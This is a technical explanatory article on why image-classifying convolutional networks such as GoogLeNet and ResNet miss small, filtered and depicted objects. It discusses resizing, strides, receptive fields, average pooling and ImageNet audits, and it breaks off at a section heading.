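# Why convolutional networks misclassify small, distorted and depicted objects, and what the errors show about their visual representations

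## How a convolutional network classifies a photograph, and where people do better

Image classification means naming what a photograph shows by choosing from a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish", "sunglasses" or "church". Convolutional networks, which came to dominate the task in 2012, are programs that apply the same small filters at every position of an image, layer after layer. They learn these filters from photographs that people have labelled. By 2014 the best of them, GoogLeNet, came within two percentage points of a trained person's accuracy, but it failed on different pictures. It missed small or thin objects, photographs with altered colour or contrast, and depictions such as drawings and statues, while the person made almost no errors of these kinds. A common explanation is that the networks recognise texture and associated scenery rather than the structure of objects. More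 mundane explanations are also possible, and judging between them requires some knowledge of how the network processes a photograph.

### From pixels to class scores

A photograph of a man in sunglasses might be 500 pixels wide and 375 high. The network accepts only one input size, so software first shrinks the picture. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical method, which is to scale the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crop a 224-by-224 square. Scaling makes this photograph 341 by 256 and shrinks the sunglasses from 60 pixels across to 41. An object's apparent size is its size in pixels after this resizing.

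The first layer receives a grid of 224 by 224 positions with three numbers at each, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the grid, multiplies every number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Then it moves the filter along and does the same again. For all the filters of a layer at once, He and colleagues write this as

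$$y = Wx + b$$

where $x$ lists the $k^2c$ numbers under a filter $k$ positions wide, in an input with $c$ channels (three, for a colour image). Each row of $W$ holds the weights of one filter, and $b$ holds the constants. A filter of 7 by 7 on a colour image therefore has 147 weights, and a layer with 64 such filters produces 64 channels of output at every position. A fixed rule then replaces negative results with zero. Without some such bend, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

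After training, the filters in the first layer mostly detect edges and textures. Each deeper layer applies filters to the output of the layer before it, so its filters respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier layers detected.

The grid also gets coarser in later layers. A layer's stride is the number of input pixels between neighbouring positions in its output. A filter that moves two pixels at a time halves the number of positions along each side, and pooling layers reduce it further by keeping one number, usually the largest, from each small window. In a 14-layer network that He and colleagues tested, the first layer moves in steps of two, and two pooling layers then move in steps of three and two. Neighbouring positions in the last grid are therefore 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 input pixels apart, which leaves about 18 positions along each side. Each position depends on far more than 12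 pixels, because every layer combines values from neighbouring positions. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it, and in the last grid of this network it works out at 113 by 113 pixels, half the width of the picture.

GoogLeNet goes on to a stride of 32. Its final grid has only 7 by 7 positions, with 1,024 channels at each, and the network has to turn these into one answer. It does so by global average pooling: it averages each channel over all 49 positions before deciding the class. The score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of those averages. If $x_d(p)$ is the value of channel $d$ at position $p$, and $v_{cd}$ is the weight of that channel for the class, then

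$$s_c = b_c + \sum_d v_{cd}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_p x_d(p) = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_p \sum_d v_{cd}\,x_d(p)$$

On the right, the class score is the mean of 49 local scores, so shuffling the 49 positions would not change it. Arrangement within each receptive field still affects the local scores, but the last step ignores where those scores come from, and an object confined to one position supplies one forty-ninth of the evidence. The 14-layer network instead pools its last grid in blocks at several scales, which preserves roughly where things were.

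Finally, the softmax function turns the score $s_c$ of each class $c$ into a probability by dividing $e^{s_c}$ by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Training adjusts all the weights in many small steps, each of which raises the probability of the labelled class on a few training images.

### ImageNet and its measures of accuracy

Most of these training images come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset that became the standard benchmark. The subset has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidates from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the intended class. The average object fills 35.8% of its image, which is large compared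 with objects in ordinary snapshots.

Each image has one label, which does not record where the object is, so anything in the frame that helps to predict the label can shape the network's weights. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which a program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned what the object itself looks like and not only its surroundings.

Giving each image a single label also complicates scoring. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program that answers "apple" is marked wrong even though the answer is reasonable. The challenge therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose labelled class is among the model's first five guesses, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which it is the first guess. The winning entry's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the first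 large convolutional network entered, and to 6.7% with GoogLeNet in 2014.

### The comparison of 2014

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the 1,000 class names, with 13 example photographs for each, and had people pick five classes. Untrained people did badly, mainly because they did not know which classes existed. The main annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. Later papers call this one person's result "human level". GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8%. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0% on a sample of 258 images, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet.

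GoogLeNet missed 102 images and the main annotator missed 76. They both missed 30 of the same images. Unrelated errors would have overlapped on about five, so some pictures were hard for both or had labels that nobody could guess. GoogLeNet alone missed 72 images, and the annotator alone missed 46. The paper's significance test (one-sided p = 0.022) treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. A paired test on the 118 images that only one of them missed gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the annotator's lead was probably real.

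The authors then went through the errors by hand and sorted them.

| Type of error | GoogLeNet (102 errors) | Main annotator (76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the image | 24 (24%) | 12 (16%) |
| Wrong label in the test set | about 5 | about 5 |
| Object small or thin | 22 (21%) | 0 |
| Filter altering colour or contrast | 13 (13%) | 0 |
| Abstract representation | 6 (6%) | 0 |
| Closely related classes, such as dog breeds | 7 (7%) | 28 (37%) |
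| Annotator unaware that the class existed | not applicable | 18 (24%) |
| Too few example images | not applicable | 4 (5%) |

Small objects, filters and abstract representations account for 41 of GoogLeNet's 102 errors. Roughly another quarter involve extreme close-ups, rotated views, heavy occlusion, collages or objects identifiable only by the text on them. Most of the annotator's errors, by contrast, came from not knowing a species or not knowing the list of categories, and the authors expected practice and expert help to reduce both.

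The small objects included sunglasses on a standing person, a quill in someone's hand and an ant on the stem of a flower. Among the abstract representations were a 3D-rendered robotic scorpion, a bow drawn with a light source in a night photograph, and the shadow of a child on a swing. The researchers suggest that people recognize the small objects because they use context well. For example, a few barely visible feathers near a hand are probably a quill. This would mean that the network uses an object's surroundings too little or uses them badly, whereas networks are usually criticized for relying on surroundings too much.

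They also predicted that robustness to filters, rotations and collages, and reasoning over several scales, should be relatively easy to achieve. They thought abstract representations might be harder.

The table does not establish that filters, small objects or abstract representations caused GoogLeNet's errors. One person supplied nearly all the human data, and the researchers devised the categories after seeing the errors. They examined only one network, though they suspected that others would fail similarly. The most serious gap is that nobody counted the filtered photographs among the 1,398 images that GoogLeNet classified correctly. Filtered photographs made up 13% of its errors. If they also made up 13% of the images it classified correctly, filters made no difference. If they made up only 3% of those images, or 42, then GoogLeNet misclassified 13 of 55 filtered photographs, or 24%,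 against about 6% of the rest. The published counts fit either case. Only one of the annotator's 76 errors involved a filtered photograph, and the researchers did not blame the filter for it. This is a crude hint that filters were uncommon, but the annotator's errors were largely on animals, which people may filter less often than they filter portraits or street scenes. The same comparison is missing for small objects and for abstract representations, where the evidence is even weaker because there were only six errors.

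### Which classes were hard

A second analysis in the same paper includes the successes. For each of the 1,000 classes, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best top-5 accuracy that any entry had reached between 2012 and 2014. This deliberately optimistic measure averaged 94.6% across the classes. It was 100% for 121 classes and 59.0% for the worst class. Hard classes included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant".

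Small size alone is a poor guide to which classes a network misclassifies. The correlation between a class's average object scale (the share of the image that the object fills) and its classification accuracy was only 0.14, which explains about 2% of the variation. This is consistent with the 22 small-object errors, because a class average doesn't show the one photograph in which the sunglasses are tiny. When the program also had to draw a box around the object, the correlation rose to 0.40. One possible reason is that a network can often infer the label "swimming trunks" from a beach and a bare torso, but this doesn't help it place the box.

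Accuracy also varied with the real-world size of the object. With scale in the image held equal, it was between 93.6% and 93.9% for classes of extra small, small and medium objects, 97.0% for large ones such as lions and schooners, and 96.4% for extra large ones such as mosques, boathouses and toyshops. On the box-drawing task, the large classes scored 82.4% and the extra large ones 73.4%. The paper concludes that very large objects tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help in classifying the picture but not in locating the object. That is plausible, but the extent of a toyshop is also hard to define, so part of the drop may come from uncertainty about where the correct box should be.

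Texture made a clearer difference. People rated how textured the objects in each class are, and accuracy was 90.5% on untextured classes against 94.6% on classes with a little texture, again with scale held equal. Man-made classes were harder overall (92.8% against 97.0% for natural ones), but the gap remained within both groups. This is consistent with the idea that networks rely on surface pattern, which later experiments supported directly. The gap could also have other causes, because untextured objects such as hooks and bottles are also thin, shiny or transparent, and a shiny object looks different in every photograph.

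### What later audits found

In early 2015, only months later, Kaiming He and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94% for a group of networks, slightly below the human annotator's 5.1%. The annotator's figure came from 1,500 images and has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, so the difference is too small to show that the networks did better. Two classifiers with equal error rates can also fail on entirely different images, so several groups examined the individual failures.

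In *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?*, Lee, Agarwal and Kim (2017) had one observer sort 400 failures of an ensemble with 3.29% error. In 227 of them, the problem was mostly with the labels. The predicted and labelled classes meant nearly the same thing, the labelled object was not the prominent one, or the label was simply wrong. Another 43 images were hard even for people. Most of the remaining 130, the clear failures, had distorted lighting or motion blur. This resembles the 2014 finding about filters and has the same weakness, since nobody counted how many blurred or badly lit images were classified correctly.

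Labels were a larger problem than the 2014 paper estimated. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that more than a fifth of ImageNet images contain objects from several classes, and that the label often does not match what people consider the main object. A classifier can therefore be marked wrong for a correct description that differs from the chosen label, as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out. The 2014 paper reported five wrong labels in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, put the rate in the validation set at 6% or more. The organisers had split one pool of images at random into validation and test sets, so the difference must come mainly from how strictly people checked the labels.

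A fair comparison between people and networks needs less noisy labels than these. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on such a comparison for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Three of them reviewed every prediction that 72 models made on about 40,000 images and accepted any class that was in the picture. Five of the team then trained at length and labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that four of the team had built earlier by closely following ImageNet's procedure.

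On ImageNet, the best person scored 97.3% and the best model 95.5%. All five people also beat models from early 2015 by 3 to 9 points, so the claim of superhuman accuracy had been premature. The gap was widest on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where the best person exceeded 99% on both ImageNet and the newer ImageNetV2, while the best model reached 95% and 89% respectively. Every model was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while the people's scores changed by less than one point.

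People and models tended to fail on different kinds of images. All five people missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, such as a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Three of the five people had seen the test images in the earlier review, but they waited six months before training, and the person with the best score had not seen them.

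Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, supplied the kind of comparison that was missing in 2014. Annotators set each of the 50,000 validation images beside three typical images of its class and ticked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, background, size, lighting or texture. For each factor the authors computed an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate on images with the factor}}{\text{overall error rate}} = \frac{\text{share of the factor among errors}}{\text{share of the factor among all images}}$$

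A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. Across 2,200 models, the factors most associated with errors were texture, subcategory (an unusual breed or type within the class) and occlusion. These three had ratios between 2.0 and 2.1 for a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention. Texture had a ratio of about 2.5 for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Differences in shape were also associated with more errors, but pose, background and colour were not, although annotators ticked them far more often.

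This gives some support to the texture reading. But the texture factor means that the object's surface differs from that of typical examples, as with a sheared sheep. Sheared sheep are also rare, so their rarity may contribute to the errors. Texture was the main difference in only 283 images. Mistakes in the original labels also concentrate on the same factors as the models' errors, so wrong labels may account for part of the excess.

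ImageNet-X provides limited evidence about the three kinds of picture from 2014. Its colour factor covers the object's own colour, not filters applied to the photograph. Style, which includes sketches, was the main difference in 44 images, and the best models had nearly closed the gap there. Small size was the main difference in 1,449 images, and ImageNet-X lists it neither among the worst factors nor among those that models handle well.

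Larger models made even fewer mistakes, but some were still obvious. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five review all 676 apparent mistakes that a three-billion-parameter vision transformer made on 20,000 images. The panel excluded 298 because the prediction was right or arguable, or the label was at fault. Of the remaining 378, 64.0% confused closely related classes, and 14.3% gave a near match for an object outside the 1,000 classes. The panel attributed 13.8% to spurious correlation, a category for answers that surrounding cues may have prompted or that bore no resemblance to the labelled object. The last 7.9% were unusual examples of their class. About 40% of the mistakes would be obviously wrong to anyone who knew the classes. Measured against the corrected labels, the model was more accurate overall than the best person from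 the 2020 study (97.8% to 97.4%) but less accurate on objects (98.1% to 99.0%).

Some of the panel's cases show how associations form. The model labeled a desk with a mouse, a monitor and a screen "desktop computer", although there was no computer. It labeled another image "dishwasher". Eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view, so the model had in effect learned to associate the word with piles of dishes.

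Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts errors into the panel's categories and ran it on 962 models. As models became more accurate, the share of severe, unexplained errors fell. The share due to spurious correlation rose for man-made objects, to as much as 15% of errors in the best models, and stayed roughly constant for organisms. At equal accuracy, modern convolutional networks and transformers had similar rates of severe failure. The result on spurious correlation calls for caution because the program assigns an error to that category only when the wrong answer and a correct label are ImageNet classes that often appear together, such as skis and ski masks. Of the 52 errors that the human panel had attributed to spurious correlation, the program put seven in that category.

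### Explanations that compete

The usual explanation of the 2014 errors combines two claims. The first is that the network relies on texture, meaning repeated local surface patterns described by statistics that ignore where each piece lies. It should therefore misclassify a stone lion, which has a lion's outline but the surface of a wall. The claim's sharpest prediction is that when a picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, the network will choose the class that matches the texture. The second claim is that the network relies on associative cues, which are things outside the object that predict its label, such as a background or a companion object. It should therefore name absent objects when the things that usually appear with them are present, and miss objects that are in unusual places. If both claims hold, the errors reveal something about what the network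 has learned an object to be.

One of three rival explanations is lost signal, meaning that resizing, strides and pooling remove or dilute the evidence before the network forms its class scores. If so, enlarging a small object should make it recognisable without any change to the network. Lost signal does not explain why a network misclassifies a statue that fills the frame.

Unfamiliar image statistics are a form of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. A filter changes contrast and colour across the whole picture, and weights fitted to ordinary photographs may work poorly on the result, whatever the object is. If so, training on altered photographs should improve accuracy for all classes.

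Gaps in the training data are a narrower cause of error. The training set may have had no examples of a class in a particular form. In that case, adding some would fix the error but do little for other classes.

A single error can have several possible explanations. Vasudevan and colleagues describe a hammer standing upright outdoors, which their model called a shovel. The photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the training set were all shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was upright or even outside. The model may have relied on the lawn, or its training set may have lacked upright hammers, and we can't tell which from the photograph alone. To find out, someone would have to try moving the hammer indoors and, separately, adding upright hammers to the training set, and see which change corrects the answer.

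## How small objects are lost inside the network

Lost signal is the easiest of these explanations to examine on paper, because a network's strides determine how much space an object occupies at each layer. In a photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, an ant on a daisy might be about 20 pixels long and 20 wide. Resizing shrinks the ant, the strides shrink it further, and the final layer averages its features with those from the rest of the picture.

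### Resizing

Scaling the shorter side from 375 pixels to 256 multiplies every length by 0.68. The ant shrinks to about 14 pixels across and covers roughly 190 pixels instead of 400. Each new pixel averages about one and a half old pixels in each direction, so a leg one pixel wide blends with the petal behind it and loses about a third of its contrast.

Kong and Henao (2021), in *Efficient Classification of Very Large Images with Tiny Objects*, tested how shrinking road photographs of 1,280 by 960 pixels affects the recognition of speed-limit signs. EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, scored 79.1% at full resolution and 65.9% when they halved each side. Their own network, which uses a small copy of the picture to choose ten tiles and then classifies only those tiles at full resolution, scored 92.6%. Using full resolution alone therefore closed only about half of the gap between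 65.9% and 92.6%. Most of the rest probably came from leaving out the irrelevant road scene, but this split is rough because the two networks also differ in design and there were only 747 training images.

Shrinking a picture removes detail and also makes the picture unfamiliar to the network. In *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, Singh and Davis (2017) reduced ImageNet photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels a side, enlarged them to 224 and gave them to ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers. Accuracy fell as the reduced size got smaller. Enlarging the pictures could not restore the lost detail, but training the network further on these blurred pictures raised its accuracy. Part of the drop must therefore have come from the network's lack of practice with blur.

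### Downsampling

GoogLeNet halves its grid five times between the input and the last layer.

| Grid | Input pixels per step | Width of the ant in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 (input) | 1 | 14 |
| 112 by 112 | 2 | 7 |
| 56 by 56 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 28 by 28 | 8 | 1.7 |
| 14 by 14 | 16 | 0.9 |
| 7 by 7 | 32 | 0.4 |

The first two halvings happen almost at once, when the network has computed little more than edges and simple patterns. Singh and Davis warn that these halvings can wipe out most of the signal from a small object. In the final grid, the ant is less than half a cell wide, so its outline can no longer appear as a pattern across the grid and can be encoded only in the channel values of one or a few cells.

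Fewer positions need not mean less information, because the number of channels grows. Each final cell covers a block of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values and stores 1,024 values. Those values are plenty to represent an ant if training has produced filters that do so.

In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) painted an 8-by-8-pixel square at a random place in ordinary photographs and trained ResNet-family networks, which also have a total stride of 32, to tell black squares from red ones. Accuracy eventually passed 99%. Information about a patch a quarter of a cell wide can therefore survive all the downsampling when the task depends on it, although black is much easier to tell from red than an ant is from a beetle.

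The same experiment showed that strides make some pixels count for more than others. A filter three pixels wide that moves two at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 enter two sums, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 enter only one. Over many layers this produces a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels. When Kim and colleagues widened these filters to even sizes, ResNet-101 needed about 10 passes through the training data to reach 90% accuracy on the squares, down from 28. The same change lowered its accuracy on ordinary object recognition by about one percentage point. So the weak pixels slow the learning of small details without preventing it, and they do no harm for large objects.

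### Effective receptive fields

The final cell over the ant also responds to the ant's surroundings, because its receptive field extends far beyond its own 32-pixel block, and in many networks beyond the edges of the picture. But pixels near the centre of the field influence the cell much more than those near its edge. The region with a non-negligible influence is called the effective receptive field.

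Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain its shape by the number of paths from each pixel to the output. With two layers of filters three positions wide, the central pixel can reach the output by three paths, its neighbours by two and the outermost pixels by one. With $n$ layers of filters $k$ wide, the numbers of paths are the coefficients of

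$$(1 + z + z^2 + \dots + z^{k-1})^n$$

If all weights are equal, influence is proportional to these numbers, which approach a bell curve as layers accumulate. Its standard deviation and the width of the full field are

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}, \qquad \text{width} = n(k-1)+1$$

Twenty layers of filters three pixels wide have a full receptive field 41 pixels wide. The influence of those pixels on the output has a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of it comes from the middle 15 pixels, the effective field. As the number of layers $n$ increases, the full field widens in proportion to $n$, but the effective field widens only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

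This derivation assumes equal or random weights and a stride of one. Larger strides and training both widen the effective field. Luo and colleagues studied a network that labels every part of a street scene and has a full field of 505 pixels. Its effective field grew during training from about 100 pixels across to about 150. Kim and colleagues report that ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has a full field of 427 pixels and an effective field with a standard deviation of 62 to 65. The much deeper ResNet-152 has a full field of 1,451 pixels, but its effective field is slightly narrower than that of ResNet-50. *InternImage* (2022) shows that the influence stays close to one point in a trained ResNet-101, and *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) shows the same for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

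If a bell curve of ResNet-50's width is centered on the ant, these figures give a rough estimate that the ant's 14-by-14 square has just under 1% of the total influence on that cell. The petals, stem and background have the rest. The curve is an average over many images and channels, and a single channel can still respond strongly to an ant-like pattern.

The gap between full and effective receptive fields therefore doesn't explain why the network loses the ant, since the ant would fill more of a narrower field. The gap matters more for large objects, whose parts may be too far apart for any one unit to combine.

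### Averaging over the grid

With global average pooling, the class score $s_c$ is the mean of 49 local scores, plus a constant that we can ignore here. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used this decomposition in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to map which regions of a photograph support each class.

Suppose that one cell scores 20 for "ant" and the other 48 score zero, while thirty cells score 1 for "daisy" and the rest score zero. Then

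$$s_{\text{ant}} = \frac{20}{49} \approx 0.41, \qquad s_{\text{daisy}} = \frac{30}{49} \approx 0.61$$

The network classifies the image as "daisy", although the evidence for the ant in its own cell is twenty times as strong as the evidence for the daisy in any cell. After the softmax, "daisy" is about 1.2 times as probable as "ant". "Ant" would rank first only if its local score were above 30.

The example uses invented numbers and simplifies a good deal. Neighbouring receptive fields overlap, and in ResNet-50 the centres of adjacent cells are only half a standard deviation apart. A real ant would therefore raise the "ant" score in several cells, and four cells scoring 10 each would be enough to put "ant" ahead of "daisy". But local scores can also be negative, so cells full of petals may lower the overall score for "ant". Local scores have no upper limit either, so if small ants were common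 in the training set, training could increase the relevant weights until one cell outweighed all the others.

The 2014 comparison counted an error only when the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses. In the example, "ant" comes second, so the answer would count as correct. For a top-5 error, five other classes would each have to average more than ant's 0.41. Weak, scattered evidence for other flowers, bees and butterflies might produce that, but a dominant daisy alone would not.

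One remedy is to take the highest local score instead of the mean, which would put the ant ahead by 20 to 1. Zhou and colleagues trained a modified GoogLeNet both ways, with a finer grid of 14 by 14. Top-1 error on ImageNet was 35.0% with the mean and 35.6% with the maximum, so averaging does little harm on ImageNet as a whole. They did not split the result by object size. Most ImageNet objects are large, and an object that fills a third of the frame loses little in an average, so the overall figure could easily hide a gain from the maximum on tiny objects and a loss on large ones.

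### Objects look larger in training

Whether one cell can outweigh the rest depends on the images the network was trained on. According to Singh and Davis, the median object spans 55.4% of the image's side in ImageNet, but only 10.6% in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

The usual way of preparing training images widens the mismatch. Software cuts out a random region that covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, so it often magnifies the object. At test time it takes a central square at a fixed scale. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out the effect on apparent size. For a square photograph, if $\sigma$ is the side of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph's side, then

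$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{256}{224}$$

where $r$ is the apparent size of the same object in each setting. As $\sigma$ runs from 0.28 to 1, the object's size at test ranges from about a third of its training size to slightly more than its training size. On average it is 0.8 times as large.

Random cropping during training creates a second difficulty for small objects. The average crop covers 54% of the picture, so it has a 46% chance of leaving out a tiny object at a random position. If the missing object is an ant, the crop is still labelled "ant", and training on it can only strengthen the link between that label and the rest of the picture.

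If objects are too small at test time, enlarging the test image should help without retraining. ResNet-50 accepts images of sizes it wasn't trained on because it averages over a grid of any size. Touvron and colleagues trained it at 224 pixels and tested it at several resolutions. They then retrained only the last normalisation layer and the classifier for each resolution and tested it again.

| Test resolution | Top-1 accuracy | After retraining the last layers |
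|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| 224 | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| 288 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| 448 | 76.6% | 78.4% |

Without retraining, accuracy is highest at a test resolution of 288 pixels. At 224 pixels, objects appear 0.8 times as large as in training. At 288 they are 1.29 times as large as at 224, which brings them almost exactly to their training size. At 448 they are about 1.6 times their training size.

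The averages also change, because a 448-pixel image produces a 14-by-14 grid and each average covers 196 cells instead of the 49 at 224 pixels. Averages over more cells vary less, and fewer channels average exactly zero. The classifier's weights fit the values that occur at 224 pixels. Retraining the last layers recovers 1.8 points at 448 pixels, so the shift in the averages explains much of the reversal. The remaining decline between 384 and 448 pixels is probably due to objects becoming too large. *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* (2021) reports a similar limit for networks that locate objects, and attributes it to greatly enlarged objects outgrowing the effective receptive field.

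To check the role of random cropping, Touvron and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with crops of a fixed size. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, and fell to 71.7% at 384, so random crops cause most of the mismatch. They are still useful, because the network trained with them was 2.4 points more accurate at 224 pixels.

The gain of 1.4 points from larger test images is an average over all of ImageNet. It may be greater for small objects, and not every photograph contributes to it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of several resolutions. The 192-pixel network was right and the 96-pixel network wrong on 12.5% of validation images, while the reverse was true of 5.2%. Two separately trained networks would disagree on some images even at the same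 resolution, so only part of that 5.2% is due to resolution.

### Controlled tests with tiny objects

The effect of object size is hard to isolate in photographs, because small objects tend to appear in characteristic places, such as a ball on a sports field. Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Needles in Haystacks*, avoided this problem by scattering handwritten digits over a blank canvas. The network's task was to detect whether the canvas contained a 3. Each digit was always 28 by 28 pixels, while the canvas grew from 64 to 1,024 pixels a side, with 2 to 400 other digits as clutter. The 3 therefore kept all its detail as its share of the image fell in steps from 19.1% to 4.8%, 1.2%, 0.3% and 0.075%.

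With 11,276 training images, half of which contained a 3, the best networks generalised reasonably well when the digit filled more than 0.3% of the canvas. When the digit was smaller, accuracy on new images was poor or no better than guessing. The ant in the example covers about 0.4% of the network's input, close to this limit. It is very small for ImageNet, where Pawlowski and colleagues put the smallest objects at about 1% of the image.

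More training data helped, especially at small ratios. With training sets of 1,400 to 22,552 images, the number of images needed for a given accuracy rose steeply as the digit's share of the image fell. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and most of them show large objects, so it offers far fewer small examples than these networks had. Networks with more filters also did better on the digits, perhaps because they had more capacity to learn to ignore clutter.

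The best receptive field size depended on what distinguished the target. For digits, fields of 33 and 177 pixels did much better than fields of 9 pixels, which are too small to cover a whole digit. In a parallel test, where the network had to detect cancer in microscope images of tissue, the 9-pixel fields did best, presumably because the relevant evidence is fine texture and larger fields include misleading patterns.

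They also compared four ways of pooling the final grid, including the mean, the maximum and a learned weighting. All four performed similarly when digits filled a large part of the canvas. At small ratios the maximum was best, as the ant example suggests. But in the tissue images, the mean and the learned weighting were best at the smallest ratios. This may be because a cancerous region supplies weak evidence in many places, which a maximum ignores, but the tissue data came from at most 235 distinct lesions per training set, too few for a firm conclusion.

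Part of the problem arose during training. On the largest canvases, some networks failed to fit even their training images, although the same designs could memorise as many images of random noise. When digits fill the canvas, the label gives the network little information about which of the hundreds of shapes determined it. The task is simpler than ImageNet in having only two answers, but its clutter is denser than the background of most photographs.

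### Shifts of a single pixel

A network's answer also becomes less stable when objects are small. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shrank ImageNet photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel. When the photograph was about 220 pixels in size, the move changed the top guess roughly 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, it changed it roughly 30% of the time in the newer networks they tested. Enlarging the photograph by one pixel had similar effects. The probability of ResNet-50's top class moved by about nine percentage points on average, so these were not just near-ties.

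Strides explain how such a small change can matter. Suppose a filter responds only when an ant's head is exactly at its centre, and its layer has a stride of two, so the network applies the filter at every second pixel. The filter responds if the head lies on one of these pixels, but if the picture then moves by one pixel, it responds nowhere and adds nothing to the final average. With a total stride of 32, the features are sure to stay the same, apart from effects at the edges, only when the picture shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions, which is the case for one in 1,024 shifts.

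Azulay and Weiss confirmed the role of strides using CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. A network without any downsampling classified each picture the same way after every shift and was about as accurate as an ordinary network. That design would take too much computation for large photographs. It takes less computation to blur each layer's output before downsampling, but even with blurring, one-pixel shifts of the shrunken photographs still changed about 15% of classifications.

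Training also contributes, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame, and networks learn stable responses mainly for pictures composed this way. When ordinary crops with no black background were shifted by one pixel, the answer almost never changed for photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. The black-background test therefore combines small size with an unusual layout. A shift can also correct a wrong answer, so not every changed answer is a new error.

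Newer networks are less sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the frame and another enters. A random one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 5.5% of images with ResNet-50, 2.1% with a large ConvNeXt and 2.4% with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. When they picked the most damaging one-pixel shift for each image, the figures rose to 14%, 6% and 7%.

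The internal features remained less stable than the class names. For each image, Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2's features to find the most similar of 1,300 other images of the same class. The most damaging one-pixel shift changed the match in 38% of cases. They did not report results by object size, so it is unclear how much the newer networks have reduced the extra instability of small objects.

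### Small-object errors without texture or scenery

These mechanisms can operate even in a network that does not mistake texture for shape. On Pawlowski and colleagues' canvases, a 3 differs from its neighbours only in shape and has no usual surroundings, yet networks still missed it when it was small enough. Dilution and a shortage of small examples could in principle explain all 22 of GoogLeNet's small-object errors. We would need its local scores on those photographs to find out how many they do explain, and the 2014 paper does not give them.

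The wrong labels are a partial test of whether a network relies on scenery. If it labels a picture of an ant on a daisy "daisy," the flower is really there, and averaging can produce the error even if the network has learned no connection between ants and daisies. Such errors are therefore weak evidence that it relies on scenery. Averaging alone would not explain a "bee" label for a flower with no insect on it, because averaging only adds up local evidence. Strong evidence for the absent bee would have to come from a patch that resembles one, or from surroundings that training has linked to the label.

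The misclassified quill in someone's hand is harder to explain by dilution alone, because the network's input included the hand as well as the feathers. The final average ignores position, so the hand could help identify the quill only if the network had filters that responded to feathers and hand together within a single receptive field. It would have to learn those filters from photographs of people holding quills.

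## What cropping and enlarging restore

Cropping a photograph around a small object and enlarging the crop often corrects a network's answer, as we would expect if the error came from lost signal. But this can change three things at once. It removes the background, enlarges the object in the network's input and, if software had shrunk the photograph beforehand, restores detail lost in the shrinking. A corrected answer doesn't show which change was responsible.

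### The best of 324 crops

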